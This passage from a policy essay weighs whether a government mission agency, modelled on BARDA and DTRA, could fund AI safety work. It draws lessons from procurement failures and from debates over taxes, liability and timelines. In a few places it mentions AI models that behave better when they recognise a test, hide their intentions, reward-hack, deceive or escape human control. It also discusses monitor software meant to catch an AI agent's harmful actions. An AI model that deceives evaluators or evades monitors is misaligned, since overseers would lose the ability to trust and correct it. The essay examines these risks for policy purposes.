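Kadlec made the final decision. Emergent had paid him as a consultant in 2013 and 2014, which he said involved speaking at conferences. He told the Times that Emergent's vaccine was further along than the others and needed two doses instead of three, which would free money for other needs. This was a reasonable argument for buying the vaccine, but ending support for its rivals left the government dependent on Emergent. In April 2025 South Korea approved an anthrax vaccine based on newer technology, the first of its kind in the world, according to BioWorld. It could eventually become a second source, but the FDA would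 have to approve it first.

The other safeguard was an annual review in which experts from several agencies recommended what the stockpile should hold. HHS suspended these reviews during a reorganization, so officials relied on old reviews and their own judgment to guide purchases for fiscal years 2020 through 2022. GAO found that when the reviews resumed, they did not meet most of the requirements Congress set in 2019.

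HHS has also struggled to keep spare factories ready for a pandemic. The government had supported several centers for this purpose since 2012, including Emergent's Baltimore plant. HHS planned a replacement program, but GAO's *Medical Countermeasure Development* found it unclear how the new program would deal with the known problems.

### The "Bank of BARDA"

BARDA receives its money through a larger HHS office, ASPR. For about a decade, ASPR used some of BARDA's money for its own expenses, and employees called the practice the "Bank of BARDA". An anonymous whistleblower reported it to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2021), which handles such complaints from federal employees. HHS's inspector general then investigated.

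ASPR used money meant for developing vaccines and drugs to remove office furniture, buy news subscriptions and pay people who did not work for BARDA. In fiscal year 2019 alone, it took about $25 million to $26 million, or 4 to 5 percent of BARDA's funding. The inspector general concluded that ASPR had violated the Purpose Statute, which requires agencies to spend money only on what Congress provided it for.

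People sometimes quote a much larger figure from the same investigation, $517.8 million, which is the administrative spending from fiscal 2007 through 2016 that ASPR had not adequately reported to Congress. ASPR couldn't show it had spent this money properly, but the investigators did not find that it had misspent all of it.

The main safeguard was more auditing. HHS's finance office reviewed the spending and concluded that ASPR had not broken the law. The department's inspector general was not convinced. Its audit, *Fiscal Year 2018 and 2019 Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority Appropriations* (2024), examined 19 arrangements for sharing costs among ASPR's offices. In 15 of them, ASPR had based each office's share partly or entirely on the size of its budget instead of how much it used the service. BARDA has a large budget, so it could end up paying for other offices.

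For example, in 2019 BARDA paid 49 percent of the cost of a service for handling official correspondence. After ASPR started counting the tasks each office requested, BARDA's share dropped to 35 percent. ASPR said tracking actual use was often too expensive and that a consistent formula was acceptable.

The auditors also selected 30 employees whose salaries came from BARDA's money. ASPR had no records of what any of them had worked on. The auditors were able to interview 20 of them, and all 20 remembered doing work for BARDA. Their recollections are reassuring, but they are much weaker evidence than records made at the time.

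The audits have helped somewhat. ASPR now trains its managers in appropriations law and has changed how it divides some costs. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Oversight* page lists one of the auditors' five recommendations as implemented in March 2025 and the other four as open.

ASPR has proposed a new account of about $290 million to cover both staff pay and central costs. This could make it harder to charge such costs to BARDA's development money, but it might also make it harder to see what BARDA itself costs to run.

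An agency's mission can also drift openly and legally, as when DTRA absorbed the Pentagon's organization for countering roadside bombs in 2016. Roadside bombs killed many soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they are not weapons of mass destruction. Both jobs require some of the same skills, such as tracing the networks that supply weapons, but a problem that is killing people now can easily take managers' attention away from a rare catastrophe. An audit would not catch this, because nobody has misused any money.

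### A plant for rocket fuel that Russia had already used

In April 1995 DTRA's predecessor hired the American company Thiokol to design and build a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Russia had about 30,000 metric tons of heptyl, a toxic fuel from its dismantled missiles, and the plant was to turn it into industrial solvent. In February 2002 Russian officials told the Defense Department that they had used the fuel for commercial space launches.

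By that July, DTRA had spent $95.5 million on plants to process the fuel and the oxidizer burned with it. It committed at least $164.5 million in total to disposing of the two liquids, including $51.1 million for railcars, cranes, storage containers and related services.

The second failure was a planned plant for disposing of solid-fuel rocket motors, which local opposition in Russia stopped before construction. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General examined the project in *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003). GAO put the combined cost of the two failures at almost $200 million.

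The fuel project wasted money but left no dangerous stockpile, because the Russians had burned the fuel themselves. Thiokol had also delivered. The mistake was to spend so much without a binding Russian promise to supply the fuel. According to a National Academies summary, auditors advised DTRA to require such a commitment, along with inspection rights and remedies if Russia broke its word. They also estimated that deciding what to do with the idle plant could save more than $197,000 a month.

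DTRA took several steps to reduce the risk in later projects. GAO reported in 2005 that the Defense Department had adopted a more structured approach and was managing the program better, though problems remained. This approach was probably the most successful safeguard, but an American agency has few ways to force a foreign government to keep a promise. The arrangement in Ukraine gave better protection because the United States planned to pay for each rocket casing after Ukraine had emptied it.

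### The cancelled mRNA vaccines

On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would stop developing mRNA vaccines. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, some of which had no signed contract. HHS ended its contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several others, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let some projects in their final stages finish. In May, it had already revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

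Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced an end to some mRNA vaccine contracts after months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). He said the data showed that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He promised to move the money to "safer, broader" vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated.

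Many scientists strongly disagreed. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in his 50-year career. Kennedy was right that the COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection faded and that new variants weakened it, but their protection against severe illness and death lasted much longer, which matters more in a pandemic. Researchers can also redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine entered its first human trial about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

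Congress created BARDA by law and decides its budget. That kept the agency funded but did not protect its projects, because the law lets HHS choose among technologies. Kennedy could therefore abandon one without a vote in Congress.

Elected leaders need some freedom to reverse decisions, or they could never stop a bad project. But vaccine companies will now account for the risk of another reversal. In the earlier prize example, a company that saw only an 80 percent chance that the funder would keep its promise needed a reward 25 percent larger. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to build a laboratory or factory for BARDA.

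### The same failures in an AI agency

An AI agency would depend on leading AI developers for models to test its defenses on, former employees to judge the work, and perhaps computing power. Unlike Emergent, which relied on the government's orders, these developers have plenty of other customers and could stop working with the agency.

Suppose the agency wants software that catches 95 percent of an AI agent's harmful actions. A developer says it will withdraw access to its best model unless the agency lowers the target to 80 percent, which the developer's own software already achieves. Officials might reasonably agree, because a weaker defense tested on the best model could be more useful than a stronger one that nobody can test on it. To outsiders, that decision would look the same as one made because the developer had captured the agency.

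The agency could have independent experts write the requirement before it talks to any supplier, then publish each later change, along with who asked for it and why. Without such a record, nobody could show that the requirement had moved toward what the developer wanted.

Having more than one supplier would also help. The agency could run open-weight models on its own computers and test its defenses on them, though a defense that works on those models may fail on a company's most advanced one. Hiring is harder to fix, because a rule against employing anyone who had recently worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. It may be more practical to hire them but keep them out of decisions about their former employers.

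Drift would be harder to spot in AI than at BARDA, because AI safety research and ordinary product development often overlap, while moving office furniture is obviously not vaccine development. An agency could spend more each year on helping other departments adopt AI and still be able to defend each project individually. Receipts alone wouldn't give auditors enough information, so each contract could state which danger the work should reduce and how, and outside reviewers could check a sample every year. Employees should record their work as they do it, because by the time auditors looked into BARDA's spending, they could not reach a third of the employees they had selected.

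The agency could also build something that developers decide not to use. In the earlier example, it spends $900 million on a secure data center. By the time the center opens, the developer may have a newer model that does not run well there, or may prefer to keep its models on its own machines. Before construction starts, the agency could require the developer to sign a contract to use the center or pay part of its cost. A court could enforce such a contract against an American company much more easily than DTRA could enforce a promise from Russia. The contract would need to cover future models, or the developer could meet its obligation by storing an obsolete one.

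Political reversal may be the hardest failure to prevent, because AI policy is already changing quickly. The administration told the American testing center to pause its public reports in June 2026. A future administration could decide that some kind of safety research was slowing American companies and cancel all of it. Sharing the cost with other governments, as Britain's Alignment Project does, would let part of the work survive a cancellation.

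Contracts could also require larger cancellation payments. The government can normally end a contract whenever it likes and pay only for the work already done and the cost of closing the project. If it also had to pay half of the remaining value, cancelling $500 million of unfinished work would save only $250 million. But this would also have made it expensive for HHS to drop VaxGen, so the extra payment should apply only when the contractor has met its milestones.

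## Does the mission-agency model suit AI?

The mission-agency model suits the parts of AI safety that officials can describe and test, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, but it suits alignment research much less well. Most of the common objections apply to creating a new agency, not to other kinds of public spending. Two apply to any public funding of safety research, namely that the research might speed up the development of dangerous AI and that it might not reduce the risk at all.

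### Companies create the danger

No one creates asteroids, so NASA has no one to regulate or charge for protection against them. A few identifiable companies build the most advanced AI and profit from it, so it seems fairer to make them prevent the harm themselves. Governments already do something similar in biology, where, as Akash Wasil points out in Georgetown Security Studies Review, dangerous research is regulated and can take place only in verified facilities.

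Some people in the industry want binding rules too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical testing for leading models (Amodei, 2026). In May 2026 another group asked the US administration for mandatory safety reviews, according to Godoy of Reuters. The reviews would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train leading models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

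Rules like these work best when somebody already knows how to prevent the harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. An agency that funded more methods would be the wrong remedy for incidents that existing methods could have prevented.

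Liability could also give companies a reason to look for new methods, because a company that expects to compensate victims would rather avoid the accident. But a company can't lose more than it owns. In the earlier example, a program costing $100 million a year halves a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A company with $50 billion to lose would save only $25 million a year on average by paying for the program. It would need to have $200 billion to lose to break even.

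Insurance doesn't close this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that even the best-insured companies can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. Trout thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt several AI startups but not Google or Microsoft. The largest startups have become much richer since, so the problem now applies mostly to smaller companies and to bigger disasters.

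### Why companies underfund some safety research

Trout came to think that competition was a bigger problem than limited assets. Exploratory research is expensive at the start and rivals can often copy the results, so a company that spends heavily on preventing a rare disaster may fall behind one that doesn't. Commitments to safety can also fade. Gan (2026) recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. OpenAI later disbanded the team responsible. In a survey of machine learning experts that Trout cites, 70 percent said that safety research should have a higher priority.

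Companies may underinvest even in preventing ordinary errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates its fees. Suppose $10 million of extra training would save the travel agencies $16 million in complaints and legal trouble. If the supplier can raise its fees by only half of that saving, it would lose $2 million on the training, so it won't do it. But the travel agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits, because each wants an advantage over the others. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the victims would not be customers.

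There is little public evidence on what companies spend on AI safety. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that investment in safety roles looks like a "rounding error" compared with the money spent on making AI more powerful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but it grades safety practices more broadly. Neither source shows how much safety research a company would do if it received the full benefit of that research.

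Companies could share the cost. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one insurer that they own together. That insurer would pay for accidents at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund research that helped them all. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the article. Even so, Trout doubts that an insurer would pay for entirely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products, and concludes that public grants remain essential.

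### Making the industry pay for an agency

A levy on AI investment could fund public research with private money. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, reports that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. A levy of one-third of 1 percent on $320 billion would have raised about $1.07 billion, slightly more than BARDA's 2026 appropriation.

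There are many ways to collect the money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, AI companies' revenue and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). The Stanford economist Charles Jones has suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, could fund safety research (Gilson, 2026). An op-ed in The Asset also lists safety research as a possible use of an AI tax, which it compares with the fee that supports the BBC.

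Critics think taxing computing would be self-defeating. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that such a tax would harm American productivity and competitiveness, and quotes a Brookings study that compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. This is a serious argument against a tax high enough to make companies use much less computing. The argument is much weaker against a levy of a third of 1 percent, but a levy that small would only raise money and wouldn't make companies more careful.

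Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider paying for oversight one of three good reasons to tax AI, along with discouraging harm and sharing the gains. They note that a tax has a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while a minority of senators can block most other bills. They also warn that companies might move computing abroad, and that "AI" is hard to define for tax purposes.

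Lawmakers would also want to spend revenue from a new tax on other causes. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would use money from technology companies to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). A proposed tax on AI tokens would fund housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Even if Congress reserved the revenue for safety, it could later move the money, as it did with Project BioShield's purchase fund.

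Companies create the danger, which is a good reason to make them pay to reduce it. But this doesn't determine who should do the research, so it is a weak objection to an agency that the industry funds.

### There is no agreed test for alignment

Astronomers could measure Dimorphos's new orbit to within a minute, and the asteroid couldn't affect the result. But nobody has an agreed measure of whether a very capable AI system will do what people intend, and a system that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Wasil adds that scientists understand biological agents much better than they understand leading AI models, and that many of the worst risks come from systems that don't exist yet. The threats from AI are also more varied and include terrorists misusing a model, models escaping human control, and foreign governments deploying AI without safeguards.

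Researchers don't agree on how hard it is to develop safe advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. HHS could tell VaxGen roughly what an anthrax vaccine had to do, and the project still failed partly because the requirements were unclear. An agency that tried to order "aligned AI" would have much more trouble specifying its requirements.

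Some parts of the problem do have usable specifications, such as software proofs and secure hardware. Agencies can also pay for substitute evidence when a direct test is impossible, as BARDA did with animal studies of the smallpox drug TPOXX. An AI agency could pay for similar evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. If the methods for reducing these problems kept working as models grew, that would be some evidence that alignment is manageable.

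The comparison with TPOXX has a limit, though. Monkeypox is a close relative of smallpox, so a drug that works against one has a good chance of working against the other. Nobody knows whether today's models resemble future ones closely enough to support the same inference, and any differences might matter most once a model is capable enough to hide its intentions. Better tests would reduce this uncertainty but probably not remove it.

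The lack of a test is therefore a strong objection to an agency that buys finished solutions to alignment. It is a weaker objection to research grants, which don't require anyone to specify the answer first. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each research approach, since nobody yet knows which will work, and a grant program can similarly fund several approaches at once.

But grants are also wasted if no approach can work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even if people today place no value on future generations. In the United States that would be more than $310 billion a year, nearly 300 times BARDA's 2026 appropriation. Yet in about a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible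 or spending could not reduce it.

This is a real argument against any public program, but a weak one against a modest first attempt, because nobody knows in advance which third the world is in. Jones's figures also depend on how effective the spending is, and they don't identify hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of useful projects.

### The models, computers and researchers are in private hands

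The US government ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that developed the atomic bomb, but it has no equivalent for AI. Egan and colleagues report that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power and that private owners hold almost 94 percent of the American share. Expertise is similarly concentrated in the private sector. An agency that couldn't study the best models might spend years protecting people from the wrong ones, and it would have trouble hiring experts who could recognize the mistake.

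Mission agencies normally depend on outsiders. BARDA doesn't manufacture drugs, and a university laboratory built the DART spacecraft for NASA. Computing is also easier to obtain than the ownership figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. An agency could rent some of the rest, though these developers may be taking a larger share as they grow.

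Unreleased models are harder to get because each has only one possible supplier, which can refuse. The companies could instead do the research themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring them to devote set shares of their computing to outside customers and to safety research, preferably research that others can see.

Gan estimates what this might achieve with a simplified model. At first, a company uses 50 percent of its computing to develop stronger AI, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety. In the main scenario, the company has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months. Moving computing from customers to safety, with relatively more of it early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during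 the period.

These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, so they aren't forecasts. But they show why the source of the computing matters. Taking it from capability research rather than from customers delays stronger AI, which gives safety research more time. An outside agency could pay for the safety work but could not decide which of the company's other activities to reduce.

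Private control of leading models is therefore mainly an argument against a new agency that would do its own research on them. An agency that buys secure facilities or monitoring software needs less access to the models, and a law requiring companies to cooperate would help whichever public body did the work.

### An agency might arrive too late

Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004. BARDA signed its first contract for TPOXX almost seven years later, and the FDA approved the drug 14 years after the law. If Congress created an AI agency in January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, it would sign a comparable contract in late 2033 and have an approved product in 2041.

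Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor. Forecasts by the heads of AI companies deserve some caution, but an agency that needed until 2041 would also be too late under many slower forecasts.

AI also changes while officials are writing their requirements. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that took people about five minutes. GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, could complete tasks that took people two hours and 17 minutes, about 27 times as long. Models have improved a good deal since. Britain's Safeguarded AI program needed a new plan within two years because AI was changing so quickly.

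But TPOXX is one of the slower examples. HHS had begun buying BioThrax by January 2006, 18 months after the BioShield law, because that vaccine already existed. The engineers who built the machines later used on the Cape Ray demonstrated their first system less than five months after they were funded, because they knew the chemistry. An AI agency could also start with security methods that engineers already understand, and software doesn't need a drug trial. A secure data center with new kinds of chips would take much longer.

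AI could also shorten the research. If AI systems come to do much of the work, an agency could buy research by buying computing, instead of waiting years for universities to train people. In case automated AI research becomes dangerous, IFP has proposed setting thresholds beyond which companies would have incentives to move resources toward safety or toward wider use of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to write research agendas for automated systems before it needs them. People would still have to check the results, and the same automation would speed up work on more powerful AI, so it is unclear whether it would help safety research catch up.

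Delay is also a reason to start soon. Egan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of a threat would be inadequate, because defenses take time to develop. In Gan's model, earlier safety knowledge is more valuable because it reduces all later risk. The timing objection is the best argument against building a new agency, but it favors giving money now to bodies that can already sign contracts, such as DARPA or the Energy Department. That can also be slow, as it was with AI Forge.

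### Safety research can make AI more powerful

A better way of controlling AI can make AI more useful and so increase investment in it, whereas a better smallpox drug doesn't make smallpox more dangerous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the kinds of answers people prefer, is one of the best-known safety methods. Trout notes that companies have refined it extensively and that it remains central to leading systems. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts could also sell them to banks that now consider them too unreliable.

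Safety tools could increase the total danger, even if they made each system safer, by leading companies to use more AI. Suppose a new monitor halves the chance of a serious accident each time a company puts an AI agent in charge of critical equipment. If companies then use three times as many agents for such work, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

Officials could reduce this problem by choosing work with little commercial value. Protecting weights from foreign spies doesn't make a model more intelligent, and neither does verifying that a data center obeys limits on training. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the verification work to a dedicated project. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,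 OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Even if every project were well chosen, a large research program could let officials say they were dealing with AI risk while they allowed companies to continue as before. Fox proposed public alignment funding partly because it would be easier to agree on than regulation. But Fox also argues that companies are using this period of low public attention to become harder to regulate, by making the economy and the military depend on them. If research funding replaces regulation during this period, companies could become even harder to regulate.

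These concerns apply to grants as much as to a new agency, but they apply more to some programs than to others. They should rule out a program for making AI agents more reliable at office work, but not one for detecting stolen weights.

### A safety agency might join the race

Government officials may care more about staying ahead of China than about making AI safe. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at all mental tasks. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump was still resisting calls for a slowdown in September 2026. AI companies have moved in a similar direction. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

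Safety can also become an argument for building more powerful AI. *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*, a Washington Examiner article by the president of the University of Arizona, urges Congress to sustain at least $3 billion a year. It argues that a partnership between government, industry and universities would let the country that builds the most capable AI also build it most responsibly. The writer chairs an Energy Department subcommittee on the Genesis Mission, for which the administration has requested $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027, about 44 times its request for CAISSI.

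Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless government project to build such AI could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would. The paper takes no position on whether the government should start one. It recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of a new model, and a team that measures risk separately from the people managing it. It also recommends that the project be able to give up on rapid development if that can't be done safely.

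A mission agency for AI safety would not have to build powerful AI, and Congress could forbid it from doing so. Improving safety can also serve the national interest. Cooperative Threat Reduction paid to secure a former enemy's warheads because stolen ones would have endangered Americans too. Egan and colleagues make a similar case for managing AI risk, arguing that a major accident could set back American AI as Three Mile Island set back nuclear power.

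That argument may persuade officials who would ignore any other, but it stops working when safety would require American companies to slow down. An agency that justified its budget by promising American leadership would find it awkward to recommend a delay or to share a useful defense with China. Keeping the work in existing departments wouldn't avoid this pressure, because DARPA and the Energy Department already have military and economic goals. Grants to independent researchers are less exposed to it, especially grants that several governments fund together.
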